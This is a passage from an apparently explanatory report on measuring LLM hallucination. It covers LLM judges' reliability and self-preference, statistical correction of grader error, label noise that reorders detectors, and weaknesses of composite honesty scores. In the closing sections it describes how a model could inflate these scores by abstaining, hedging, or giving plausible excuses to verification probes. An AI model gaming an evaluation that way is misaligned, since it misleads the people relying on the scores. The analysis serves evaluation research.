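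The comparison assumes that the two instructions mean the same thing, but no independent reader confirmed this for this version of the benchmark. Some models could apply a slightly different standard for "accurate" than for "factually correct". The study also included no OpenAI models, although many researchers use them as judges.

The software around a judge also affects its repeatability. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with itself fell from 100% to 91% when an agent program submitted the statements in batches of fifty. Researchers therefore need to measure repeatability again when they change the setup.

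Companies also replace their models, sometimes under the same name. The requests to Jev used an alias for its latest version, and the main runs did not record which version replied. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes a design for testing the effect of such updates. The design compares four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 as judges of the same examples, alongside four sizes of Qwen3.

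Changing the grading model can have a large effect on the labels. In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5 mini flagged 255 of the 499 correct answers with the faithfulness prompt, while GPT-5.4, a newer and more capable model, flagged 381. With the factual-correctness prompt, they flagged 58 and 76. Upgrading to a stronger judge can therefore make the labels worse, particularly if the prompt describes the wrong criterion. GPT-5 mini's own results also changed somewhat when it later regraded Llama's answers with the factual-correctness prompt, and its kappa with the annotator rose from 0.76 to 0.81.

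### Do judges favour their own family's answers?

A judge might be more lenient towards answers from its own model family. Higher marks alone wouldn't prove this, because those answers may be better. To test for leniency, researchers can use human labels to identify the errors, then check whether the judge misses more of them in its own family's answers than in other models' answers.

This can also happen without any preference for a familiar style. If the reference doesn't cover a false detail, the judge has to rely on what it learnt in training. If it learnt the same misconception as the model that wrote the answer, it will accept the mistake as true.

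Two of the seven judges in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, also generated some of the answers. The table shows the share of hallucinations they missed with the factual-correctness prompt, calculated from the published counts. It includes Qwen2.5 7B for comparison because that model generated none.

| Judge | Missed in Llama's answers | Missed in Gemma's answers | Missed in Mistral's answers |
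|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 51% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 33% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | 31% | 34% |

Gemma's results follow the same pattern as Qwen's, so there is no sign that it was lenient towards its own answers. Llama missed more errors in its own answers than in Gemma's, while the other two judges missed more in Gemma's than in Llama's. That could be self-preference, but Llama missed even more errors in Mistral's answers, and it was a poor judge of all three models. Valjakka and colleagues draw no conclusion from these cases. The GPT and Claude judges did not grade any answers from their own model families, so the experiment can't show whether they favour such answers.

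A researcher can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different model family. This doesn't remove errors that the families share, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

### Repeatable and wrong

A grader can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. ROUGE-L is a fixed formula, so it always gives the same answer the same score, yet it missed almost half of the hallucinations in the 900 answers. A judge that flagged every answer would also be perfectly repeatable, but its kappa with human labels would be zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a judge gets the highest possible score on their stability measure if it is wrong about every statement in the same way under both wordings.

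Running a judge repeatedly corrects only its random errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examines judges that choose the better of two answers. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs, though that verdict can itself be wrong.

If a judge has a 10% chance of misjudging any claim in any run, and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 11 runs would reduce its error rate to about 0.03%. A second judge that misjudges the same 10% of claims in every run and no others, perhaps because it treats every true addition as a hallucination, would still have a 10% error rate after the vote. The two judges would look equally accurate on a single run, and the second would look better on a test of repeatability.

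Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which the errors of nine leading judges from seven model families overlapped so much that together the judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A unanimous panel can therefore be wrong, and detecting the error requires human labels that don't depend on the judges' verdicts.

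## How far do grading errors distort published rates and rankings?

A published hallucination rate includes the grader's mistakes as well as the model's. A grader can make an accurate model look unreliable by flagging many correct answers, or make a poor model look safe by missing many hallucinations. Researchers can correct a rate for these errors if they know how often the grader makes them.

### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

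Let π be the true share of hallucinated answers, a the grader's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate. The grader flags the hallucinations that it catches and the correct answers that it misjudges, so

observed rate = π(1 − b) + (1 − π)a.

Solving for π gives

π = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The correction requires a and b to add up to less than 1, which means the grader must do better than chance.

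The counts published by Valjakka and colleagues make it possible to try the formula. Their main annotator found 134 hallucinations in Llama 3 8B's 300 answers. GPT-5 mini, with the faithfulness prompt, flagged 201 of the answers, or 67.0%. It missed three hallucinations and flagged 70 of the 166 correct answers, so a is 70/166 = 0.4217 and b is 3/134 = 0.0224. The corrected rate is

π = (0.6700 − 0.4217) / (1 − 0.4217 − 0.0224) = 0.2483 / 0.5559 = 0.447,

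which is the annotator's 44.7%. The match is guaranteed, because the error rates come from the same 300 answers. The formula becomes useful, and risky, when researchers apply those error rates to answers that nobody has labelled.

An uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. If the grader's false-positive rate a is 10% and its false-negative rate b is 20%, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below one-third and too low when it is above. Models with true rates of 10% and 60% would get observed rates of 17% and 52%. Their ranking is still correct, but the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 35. The true gap is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.7 in this example. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random.

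Very low rates are the hardest to interpret. Recent GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, but a model that made no errors would get the same score from a grader that wrongly flags 1% of correct claims. If the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative rate, which researchers usually replace with zero.

### Error rates differ between models

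The ranking is reliable only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on every model's answers, which it did not do in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues. The table shows the effect of measuring GPT-5 mini's error rates on Llama's answers and using them to correct the rates of all three models.

| Model that wrote the answers | Human labels | Observed rate | Corrected with Llama's error rates | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
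|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 67.0% | 44.7% | 42% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 57.3% | 27.3% | 37% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.0% | 89.3% | 84.8% | 80% | 1% |

The correction hardly helps for Mistral, because GPT-5 mini flagged 80% of Mistral's correct answers, nearly twice the share for Llama. Mistral's answers were longer, so they probably contained more true details that the short references did not mention. The correction also makes the comparison between models less accurate. According to the annotator, Mistral's rate is 13 points higher than Gemma's. The observed gap is 32 points, and dividing by J widens it to 58.

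Switching to a better grading prompt made the rates more accurate than correcting them for grading errors did. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5 mini's observed rates were 42.7% for Llama, 34.7% for Gemma and 53.7% for Mistral, all within about three points of the annotator's. Applying Llama's error rates to these figures would move Mistral's to 59.3%, further from the annotator's rate.

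A weak grader can reverse the ranking completely. With Llama 3 8B as the judge and the same factual-correctness prompt, the observed hallucination rates are 20.7% for Llama, 22.3% for Gemma and 12.7% for Mistral. Mistral appears the most reliable of the three, but the annotator found the most hallucinations in its answers, and the judge missed most of them.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies such comparisons in simulations and on real data. In one simulation, two models differed in accuracy by five points, and the judge had a J of 0.3 on the first model's answers. When its J was 0.6 on the second model's answers, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates gave a worse comparison than leaving them uncorrected.

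The real data were answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had similar values of J for the two models, 0.64 and 0.67. On biology, the values were 0.18 and 0.53 with the same judge, and 0.09 and 0.38 with Mistral Large. Applying the same correction to both models on biology could make the less accurate one look better, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out a tie.

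Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between models and its uncertainty. A difference near zero is necessary but not sufficient for applying one model's error rates to another. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5 mini had a J of 0.56 on Llama's answers and 0.55 on Gemma's, yet using the error rates from Llama's answers put Gemma at 27% instead of 38%, because the balance between false positives and false negatives was different. Researchers therefore need to measure both error rates on every model they compare. That requires human labels for each model, which is much of the work that sharing error rates was meant to avoid.

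### A corrected estimate from a small labelled sample

If people have to label some of each model's answers anyway, there is another way to use the labels. Prediction-powered inference starts from the hallucination rate that people find in a small random sample. It then uses the grader to adjust for the ways in which the sample may differ from the full set:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (grader's rate on the full set − grader's rate on the sample).

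The weight λ sets how much the grader's labels affect the estimate. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. A refinement called PPI++ uses the λ that makes the estimate least uncertain, so a poor grader gets a small weight.

In an invented example, people label 200 random answers from one model and find 40 hallucinations. The grader catches 36 of these and wrongly flags 32 of the 160 correct answers, so it flags 34% of the sample. It flags 37% of 10,000 further answers from the same model. The best λ is about 0.49, so the estimated hallucination rate is 20% + 0.49 × (37% − 34%) = 21.5%.

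| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 37.0% | 36.1% to 37.9% |
| Human labels alone | 20.0% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
| Correction for error rates | 24.3% | 16.7% to 31.8% |
| PPI++ | 21.5% | 17.0% to 26.0% |

The interval computed from the grader's labels alone is the narrowest and the most misleading, because it accounts for the number of answers but not for the grader's mistakes. PPI++ gives an interval about as narrow as 300 human labels alone would give. This is a useful gain, but PPI++ still needs human labels.

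The correction for error rates has a wider interval than the human labels alone. Its variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + π² b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²,

where q is the observed rate on n answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and hallucinated answers in the labelled sample. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. Grading more answers shrinks only the first term. Dividing by the square of J makes the interval very wide when the grader is poor. The method also uses the sample only to measure the grader, and ignores the fact that people found hallucinations in 20% of it.

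Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels can be enough for an interval narrower than ten points. But in their example the judge marks 30% of answers as correct and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. This implies that none of the answers is correct, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off, which narrows it. If the same judge marked half of the answers as correct, the formula above would require nearly 900 labels. Lee and colleagues reduce the number somewhat by first labelling about ten answers of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

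Prediction-powered inference fails if the labelled sample does not represent the full set. Suppose the 200 labels come from an easy test, and the 10,000 other answers come from a harder one on which half the answers are hallucinations. If the grader's error rates stay the same, it flags 55% of the new answers. PPI++ with the same λ gives 20% + 0.49 × (55% − 34%), or about 30%. The correction for error rates gives the correct figure, (55% − 20%) / 0.70 = 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason. But the harder test may also change how often the grader makes mistakes, and then both methods fail.

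The safest design is to have people label a random sample of each model's own answers to the test questions. In Fiedler's simulations, which used separate labels for each model, the intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference about as often as they should, even with a poor grader. Neither method can correct the human labels, so if the annotators apply the wrong criterion or share the grader's misconceptions, the corrected rate will contain their errors.

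### When labelling errors change the ranking of detectors

Researchers also use automatic labels to test hallucination detectors. If the labelling errors are random, they make every detector look worse without changing the order. Let α be the share of answers labelled "hallucinated" that are really correct, and β the share labelled "correct" that are really hallucinated. A detector with a true AUROC of A then has a measured AUROC of

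0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − α − β).

When α and β are both 10%, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74. But labelling errors are often systematic. If the labelling method tends to mark long answers as hallucinations, a detector that gives long answers high scores will look better than it is.

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, found this problem with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure. They tested six detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L, using a threshold of 0.3, and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table gives the mean AUROC over the three datasets for five of the detectors.

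| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, LLM judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it. EigenScore and eRank are computed from the model's hidden states. With word-overlap labels, eRank is the best detector for Llama and EigenScore is the best for Mistral, but with the judge's labels, semantic entropy is the best for both.

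The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity on one dataset, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the drop divided by the final value; divided by the starting value, it is 31%. Neither percentage conveys the change well. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so perplexity went from good to nearly useless.

The judge's labels are more accurate than the word-overlap labels, but still imperfect. Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, and their agreement with the judge was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher on ordinary answers. The researchers also counted refusals as hallucinations, so a detector gets credit for flagging "I don't know".

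#### Answer length as a detector

Answer length explains much of the change. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the ROUGE-L threshold, whether or not they were correct. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so the detector and the labels both varied with length. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers four times, the measured AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

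Janiak and colleagues then tested answer length as a detector, scoring it against the judge's labels, with five example answers in the prompt. For Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama, the variation in length reached 0.751, close to semantic entropy's 0.773.

Some of the signal in answer length may be real, because a model that does not know an answer may write a longer one. Some may come from the judge, since LLM judges disagree with people more often on long answers. Either way, length is very easy to measure, so a new detector should have to outperform it.

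#### Do the metrics agree with people?

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic measures of hallucination with existing labels for five sets of answers. Three sets came from Begin, a collection of dialogue replies, and two from HaluEval, a benchmark of dialogue and question answering. The table shows how much each measure's score varied across the sets.

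| Measure | Type of score | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | Weighted F1 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Critic, an entailment classifier | Weighted F1 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Combination of five measures | Precision-recall area | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Q², which asks questions about the answer | Precision-recall area | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Similarity to the source text | Precision-recall area | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
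| UniEval consistency score | Precision-recall area | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Random scoring would get about 0.5 on either metric. GPT-4 was the steadiest, but its average is not directly comparable with those in the lower four rows, because weighted F1 and precision-recall area measure different things. Critic, which can be compared fairly with GPT-4, beat it on two of the three Begin dialogue sets, the kind of data Critic was trained for, but did no better than chance on HaluEval.

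High agreement between measures can also be misleading. On two of the Begin sets, the consistency score and the similarity measure were both right on more than 80% of answers because they labelled every answer a hallucination, and most were. Disagreement can be misleading too. The Gemma models often abstained, so they scored poorly on similarity to the source but well when GPT-4 graded them.

### Planted errors and borrowed labels

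Some benchmarks contain errors that a model was told to make. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, show that these errors are much easier to detect than naturally occurring ones. They built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that three models wrote from supplied documents. Up to six people labelled each sentence, and 35% of the answers contained something that the document contradicted or did not mention.

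A version of Mistral 7B trained as a detector had an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval's question-answering set, whose wrong answers GPT-3.5 wrote on request. F1 combines precision and recall. The same kind of detector scored 0.671 on the RAGTruth benchmark and 0.663 on TRIVIA+ when it was trained and tested on natural errors. An untrained LLM judge scored 0.825, 0.617 and 0.694 on the three sets, in that order.

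F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are. A detector that flagged every answer would score 0.67 on HaluEval, where half of the answers are hallucinations, and 0.52 on TRIVIA+. This explains part of the gap in F1 between the two datasets, but accuracy also fell, from 99.6% on HaluEval to 72.7% on TRIVIA+, where a detector that never flagged anything would be right 65% of the time. Natural errors in long documents were even harder to detect. The trained detector's F1 was 0.73 for documents with fewer than 1,000 characters and 0.50 for those with more than 5,000.

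To find more hallucinations, the researchers kept questions for TRIVIA+ on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference. TRIVIA+ is therefore not a random sample of ordinary answers either.

They also tested what happens when labels in the test set are wrong. In one version, an LLM judge supplied the labels, and about 75% of them matched the human labels. In another, the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random. The table shows each detector's F1.

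| Detector | Human labels | LLM judge's labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

The four detectors score within three points of one another with human labels, but up to 22 points apart with the judge's labels. The detectors in the top two rows are variants of an LLM judge, so their mistakes tend to match errors in the judge's labels and be scored as correct. Flipping labels at random lowers all the scores but leaves the detectors close together.

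Errors in the training labels did less damage, lowering the trained detector's F1 by two to three points whether the errors were random or systematic. Chen and colleagues state in their introduction that systematic errors do significantly more harm than random ones, but these results do not show that.

### Scores that depend on the annotation unit

Even with good human labels, a detector's score depends on how much text the annotators mark. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores between 0.27 and 1.00 depending on whether annotators mark characters, words, names or whole sentences, when each type of annotation is scored with its usual metric.

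They also measured how much annotators disagree. On 154 English answers with several annotators each, they treated one person's marked passages as the prediction and the others' as the reference. The score for exact matches was 0.29 when the reference contained only text that most of the others had marked, and 0.07 when it contained everything that any of them had marked. A careful human annotator would therefore score very poorly as a detector on this metric.

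Their alternative, Span Coverage F1, counts a prediction as correct if it lies entirely inside a marked passage. It penalizes small differences less, and the score rose from 0.41 to 0.75 under the same change of reference. Belikova and Rykov acknowledge that marking a single character in each passage earns a perfect score, and they recommend the metric only alongside others.

### New models, tasks and languages

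*OpenHalDet* tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, with four main models. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Mathematics | Science | Use of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
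| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| MIND, a probe trained without human labels | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

A detector's score on one task does not reliably predict its score on another. SelfCheckGPT, for example, does well on mathematics but barely beats chance on science. The probes do best overall, but each dataset was split into training and test parts, so these results do not show how a probe would perform on an unfamiliar dataset. Using hidden states does not always help either. For Llama 3.2 3B, text-only, token-probability and hidden-state detectors all averaged about 0.66.

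The labels came from GPT-4o mini rather than people. None of the detectors is a version of that model, so the risk of inflated scores is smaller than in the TRIVIA+ experiment. The labels may still inflate the scores of detectors that respond to the same features of an answer as GPT-4o mini does.

Semantic entropy shows that a single published AUROC is a poor guide to performance in other settings. Its average AUROC was 0.79 in the original 2024 study, 0.71 to 0.78 in Janiak and colleagues' study, and 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering in *OpenHalDet*. *OpenHalDet* used five samples per question instead of ten, newer models and a wider range of question types, including multiple choice. Nobody has established which of these differences matters most.

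*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test of transfer to new models, a competition in Arabic. Thirteen teams took part, and the organisers ran the systems themselves on hidden questions that people had labelled. Systems could use models of up to 13 billion parameters, but no web search or other retrieval. The best AUROC was 0.772 on new questions answered by familiar models, and 0.767 when the answering models were also new.

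This suggests that a trained detector can work about as well on unfamiliar models as on familiar ones, at least within one language and one style of question. The evidence is limited, because the two results came from different teams and the second test had only 412 answers, from two models. The benchmark's makers also selected questions that reliably led models to hallucinate, so the detectors could perform differently on the questions users ordinarily ask.

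## Can one score sum up a model's epistemic integrity?

The model that does best on one measure, such as hallucination rate, citation recall, flip rate or calibration error, may do badly on another. Some researchers have therefore proposed composite scores, which combine several measures into one number. AA-Omniscience does this on a small scale by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones. The newer composites combine properties that have no common unit, so their designers have to decide how much each one counts.

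### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose two models have the following scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| Model | Avoiding fabrication | Evidence support | Stability | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Model B leads with equal weights, and Model A leads if avoiding fabrication counts for 60%. If the other two properties split the remaining weight equally, the lead changes at about 43%. More testing can't settle which weights are right, because they depend on how much harm each kind of failure does. A newspaper that prints quotations may prefer Model A, while a lawyer who needs a source for every statement may prefer Model B.

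Even if everyone agreed on the weights, a composite would still have to pass five tests:

1. Repeating the measurement gives nearly the same score.
2. The labels behind the score agree with those of careful human readers.
3. The components measure different things, so that no property counts twice by accident.
4. The score predicts errors on new tasks.
5. A model can't get a high score by abstaining or hedging throughout.

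### What the composites measure

Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, asks a model about a concept such as natural selection while shortening the reference text in steps, until none is left. At each length, another LLM conducts an interview of up to five turns. It asks for the main idea, an example, and a checkable detail about that example. It then asks for the model's opinion of an invented expert, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance". If the model accepts the expert as real, a fifth question tests how far it will elaborate. Three LLM judges rate each reply from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy and for coherence, meaning how fluent and relevant it is. Baxi combines the ratings in an index called Comprehension Integrity:

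index = (H × R) / (F + 1 − S).

H is the greatest degree of shortening at which accuracy is at least 0.70. R is the average coherence across all text lengths, F is the average accuracy of replies with coherence below 0.5, and S is the average coherence of replies with accuracy above 0.2.

The Epistemic Honesty Quotient, which Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, introduced, uses 3,000 questions that a model should usually be unable to answer. A quarter concern invented people, places or works, and another quarter concern events after the model's training data ends. The rest ask for obscure facts or for a value that the researchers have blacked out in a document. A program with fixed rules labels each reply as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unhedged correct answer or an unhedged wrong answer. The model also states its confidence in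 a separate turn. If C of N replies are unhedged and correct, and W are unhedged and wrong, then

restraint = 1 − (C + W)/N,

avoidance of false assertions = 1 − W/N,

calibration = 1 − expected calibration error, for unhedged answers only,

and the quotient is 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance + 0.25 × calibration. The researchers fixed the weights in advance and describe them as a value judgement.

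Khan and Prithula (2025), in *VECTOR7*, score a single claim instead of a model. Their main example is a chatbot's claim that someone has checked a synthetic dataset for bias. An examiner tests the claim with seven probes:

1. Describe the procedure step by step.
2. State when the check took place and who or what carried it out.
3. Carry out the same check now on a small dataset.
4. Answer the question again in a reworded or negated form.
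5. Explain whether the claim would still hold for a medical dataset.
6. Provide evidence that an outsider can check.
7. List the claim's weaknesses and state a level of confidence.

The examiner marks each probe as passed, failed, inconclusive or skipped. If two replies contradict each other, any pass involved becomes inconclusive. The seven probes have weights that add up to 1. Coverage is the total weight of the probes that the claim passed or failed, and strength is the share of that weight that it passed. Khan and Prithula suggest calling a claim credible if coverage is at least 0.60 and strength at least 0.75. With equal weights, a claim with five passes, one failure and one skipped probe has a coverage of 6/7 and a strength of 5/6, so it qualifies.

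### Two informal proposals

In *Operationalized Integrity Principles*, Hales (2026) wants reviewers to split an answer into claims instead of giving it a single overall mark. They would sort the claims into types such as empirical, causal or predictive, then pass them through a series of gates that each test for one fault, such as a precise figure based on weak evidence. A serious failure at any gate makes the answer unusable for some purposes, however good the rest of it is.

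Hales expects this to increase agreement among reviewers and make answers more accurate, but has not shown that it does either. The published evaluations illustrate how the framework behaves, but Hales acknowledges that they do not validate it. The proposal is not yet a measurement, but it is testable because Hales specifies results that would count against it, such as more hedging without more correct answers.

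The other proposal does come with measurements. A developer put 100 scientific questions to 11 commercial models and scored the replies with a program that searches for text patterns, such as citations, numerical confidence levels and admissions of ignorance. The average score was 0.92 out of 10. The developer then added seven rules to the prompt, telling the models to cite sources by name, state what they don't know and quantify their claims. The weakest model's score rose from 0.53 to 5.38.

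The rules called for much the same features as the program counted, so the result shows that a short prompt can greatly change how answers are presented, but not that the answers became more accurate. A pattern search can find a citation but can't verify that the source exists or supports the claim. The developer also suggests that some models can describe their own epistemic states, but this is based on a few of the models' own statements and is a hypothesis at most.

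### Repeatability and human labels

Şenol and colleagues provide the most thorough check of a program's labels against human ones. Two coders labelled 560 replies and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91. The program's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41, rising to 0.67 when the four labels were reduced to two, one for replies that hold back and one for replies that give an unhedged answer.

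The program mainly had difficulty recognising hedges, and in this sample it underestimated restraint by about 14 percentage points on average. It underestimated the Claude models by about 12 points less than the others, which helped them in the ranking. When Şenol and colleagues recalculated the scores from the human labels, the same four Claude models still took the top four places. But the check covered only 40 replies per model, so it is better evidence for the broad order than for any exact score.

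A model's host can also affect the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro's host cut off about a third of its replies mid-sentence. The model could rank from sixth to fifteenth depending on how the researchers treated those replies, so they left it out of the main analysis of 14 models.

Baxi's three LLM judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.82 for accuracy), but without human labels we can't tell whether they were right. Baxi estimates that having people grade all 1,800 turns would have cost about $18,000. At that rate, a sample of 200 would have cost about $2,000.

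The labels attached to Baxi's scores also need correcting. A score above 0.60 is supposed to mean "robust", and one of 0.30 or below "brittle". By these cut-offs, six of the nine models have the wrong label. GPT-5, for example, scores 0.534 but is labelled brittle. With the correct labels, five models are robust, four are in the middle category and none is brittle.

The original VECTOR7 report works through eight hypothetical claims and misapplies its own rule to one of them. That claim has enough coverage and a strength of 0.60, so it should be "not credible" under the rule, but the report lists it as inconclusive. Khan and Prithula acknowledge that examiners may mark the same reply differently unless they have strict instructions, so the method needs a test of agreement between examiners.

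### Components that overlap or pull the wrong way

Two of the three components of the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, which together carry 75% of its weight, measure almost the same thing. They differ only by C/N, the share of unhedged correct answers. On half of the questions, which concern invented things or blacked-out values, the program never counts an answer as correct, so the two components are identical. Across the 14 models, the correlation between the two components was 0.99.

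| Model | Restraint | Avoidance of false assertions | Calibration | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Calibration seems to add information that restraint doesn't capture. GPT-5.4 mini had the second-best calibration of all 14 models and the second-lowest restraint. But a small change in weights would change which model ranks first. If calibration counted for 20% instead of 25%, and the other two components kept their proportions, Claude Haiku 4.5 would overtake Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 to 0.81. Giving the four types of question equal weight within the calibration component moves Claude Sonnet 5 from first to fourth.

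Baxi's index has a more serious problem. F, a measure of accuracy, is in the denominator, so the index falls when a model's least coherent replies become more accurate. Baxi justifies this on the grounds that correct facts are of little use in a garbled reply. But GPT-5 came seventh out of nine with an accuracy of 0.982 on such replies. If that accuracy dropped to 0.50 and nothing else changed, its index would rise from 0.53 to 0.85 and it would come third.

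This may explain why models that replied more accurately to the question about the invented expert tended to have a lower index (correlation −0.82). The negative correlation is evidence against Baxi's reading of the figure, which is that detecting fabrications is the key to a high score. The judges may have given low marks for relevance to replies that rejected the question's false premise, which would have raised F and lowered the index.

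Baxi tried other formulas and found that the rankings hardly changed, but the two alternatives described in the paper also penalise F. In a simple average of the four components, with accuracy counting in a model's favour, o3 would rise from fifth to second and phi-4 would fall from sixth to last. R and S are also nearly identical, differing by no more than 0.012 for any of the nine models, so the index counts coherence twice.

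VECTOR7's optional third measure, entropy, is meant to catch claims with both passes and failures, but it adds no information because its formula uses only the strength score. With the suggested limit, it only raises the strength needed for a credible verdict from 0.75 to 0.80.

### Does the score predict errors elsewhere?

Şenol and colleagues found that a model's score on questions about invented things did little to predict its score on documents with a missing value (correlation −0.14, with a wide margin of error). Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on the first type of question and first on the second, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first and eleventh. A company that wants a model to answer questions from its own files could therefore choose badly by relying on the overall score. Scores on the other three types of question were much more closely correlated with one another (0.82 to 0.95).

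The researchers also checked that poor reading alone did not explain the low scores. They restored the missing values in 259 documents and asked the questions again, and the models answered 99.2% correctly. GPT-5.4 mini got all 259 right despite coming twelfth overall. The test was deliberately easy, so the score could still mostly reflect some more demanding ability.

Baxi reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the index and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and concludes that the index measures something new. But the comparison covers six models, too few to rule out a strong relationship. A low correlation with MMLU also would not show that the index predicts mistakes on another test, and Baxi leaves testing that prediction for future work.

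Testing VECTOR7's predictions requires claims known to be true or false. In *The Age of Epistemic Phishing*, Khan and Prithula (2026) instead asked Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 nine questions about their own design, data practices and consent mechanisms. They report that claims of transparency often collapsed under the probes, while honest refusals to disclose were often more stable. Outsiders can verify few of these claims, so the study can't establish whether those that collapsed were false. The method's designers acknowledge that a true claim may fail every probe.

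### Models that always abstain

A model that declined all 3,000 questions in the Epistemic Honesty test would get a perfect 1 for both restraint and avoidance. Its quotient would be undefined, because without any answers it would have no calibration score. But if it declined 2,999 questions and answered the last one wrongly with complete confidence, its calibration would be 0 and its quotient 0.75, higher than those of ten of the 14 models. Hedging every answer but one would have the same effect.

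Şenol and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend reporting the quotient alongside a test of questions that a model should answer. They have such a comparison for the document questions, where the models withheld an answer when the value was missing and gave it correctly when it was present in 95.8% of 3,624 pairs. The other three types of question have no matching answerable set, so high restraint on them could reflect either good judgement or a habit of refusing.

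VECTOR7 treats an unexplained refusal as a failure but a well-explained one as a pass. A model could therefore pass the request for evidence by explaining that the process is internal. If it had a plausible excuse for every probe, its claim could be rated credible without any support. In Baxi's test, constant refusals would probably score low on coherence and so lower the index. That would discourage a model from refusing every question, but it could also penalise one for rightly admitting that it has never heard of Professor Vance.

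### A single score or a profile?

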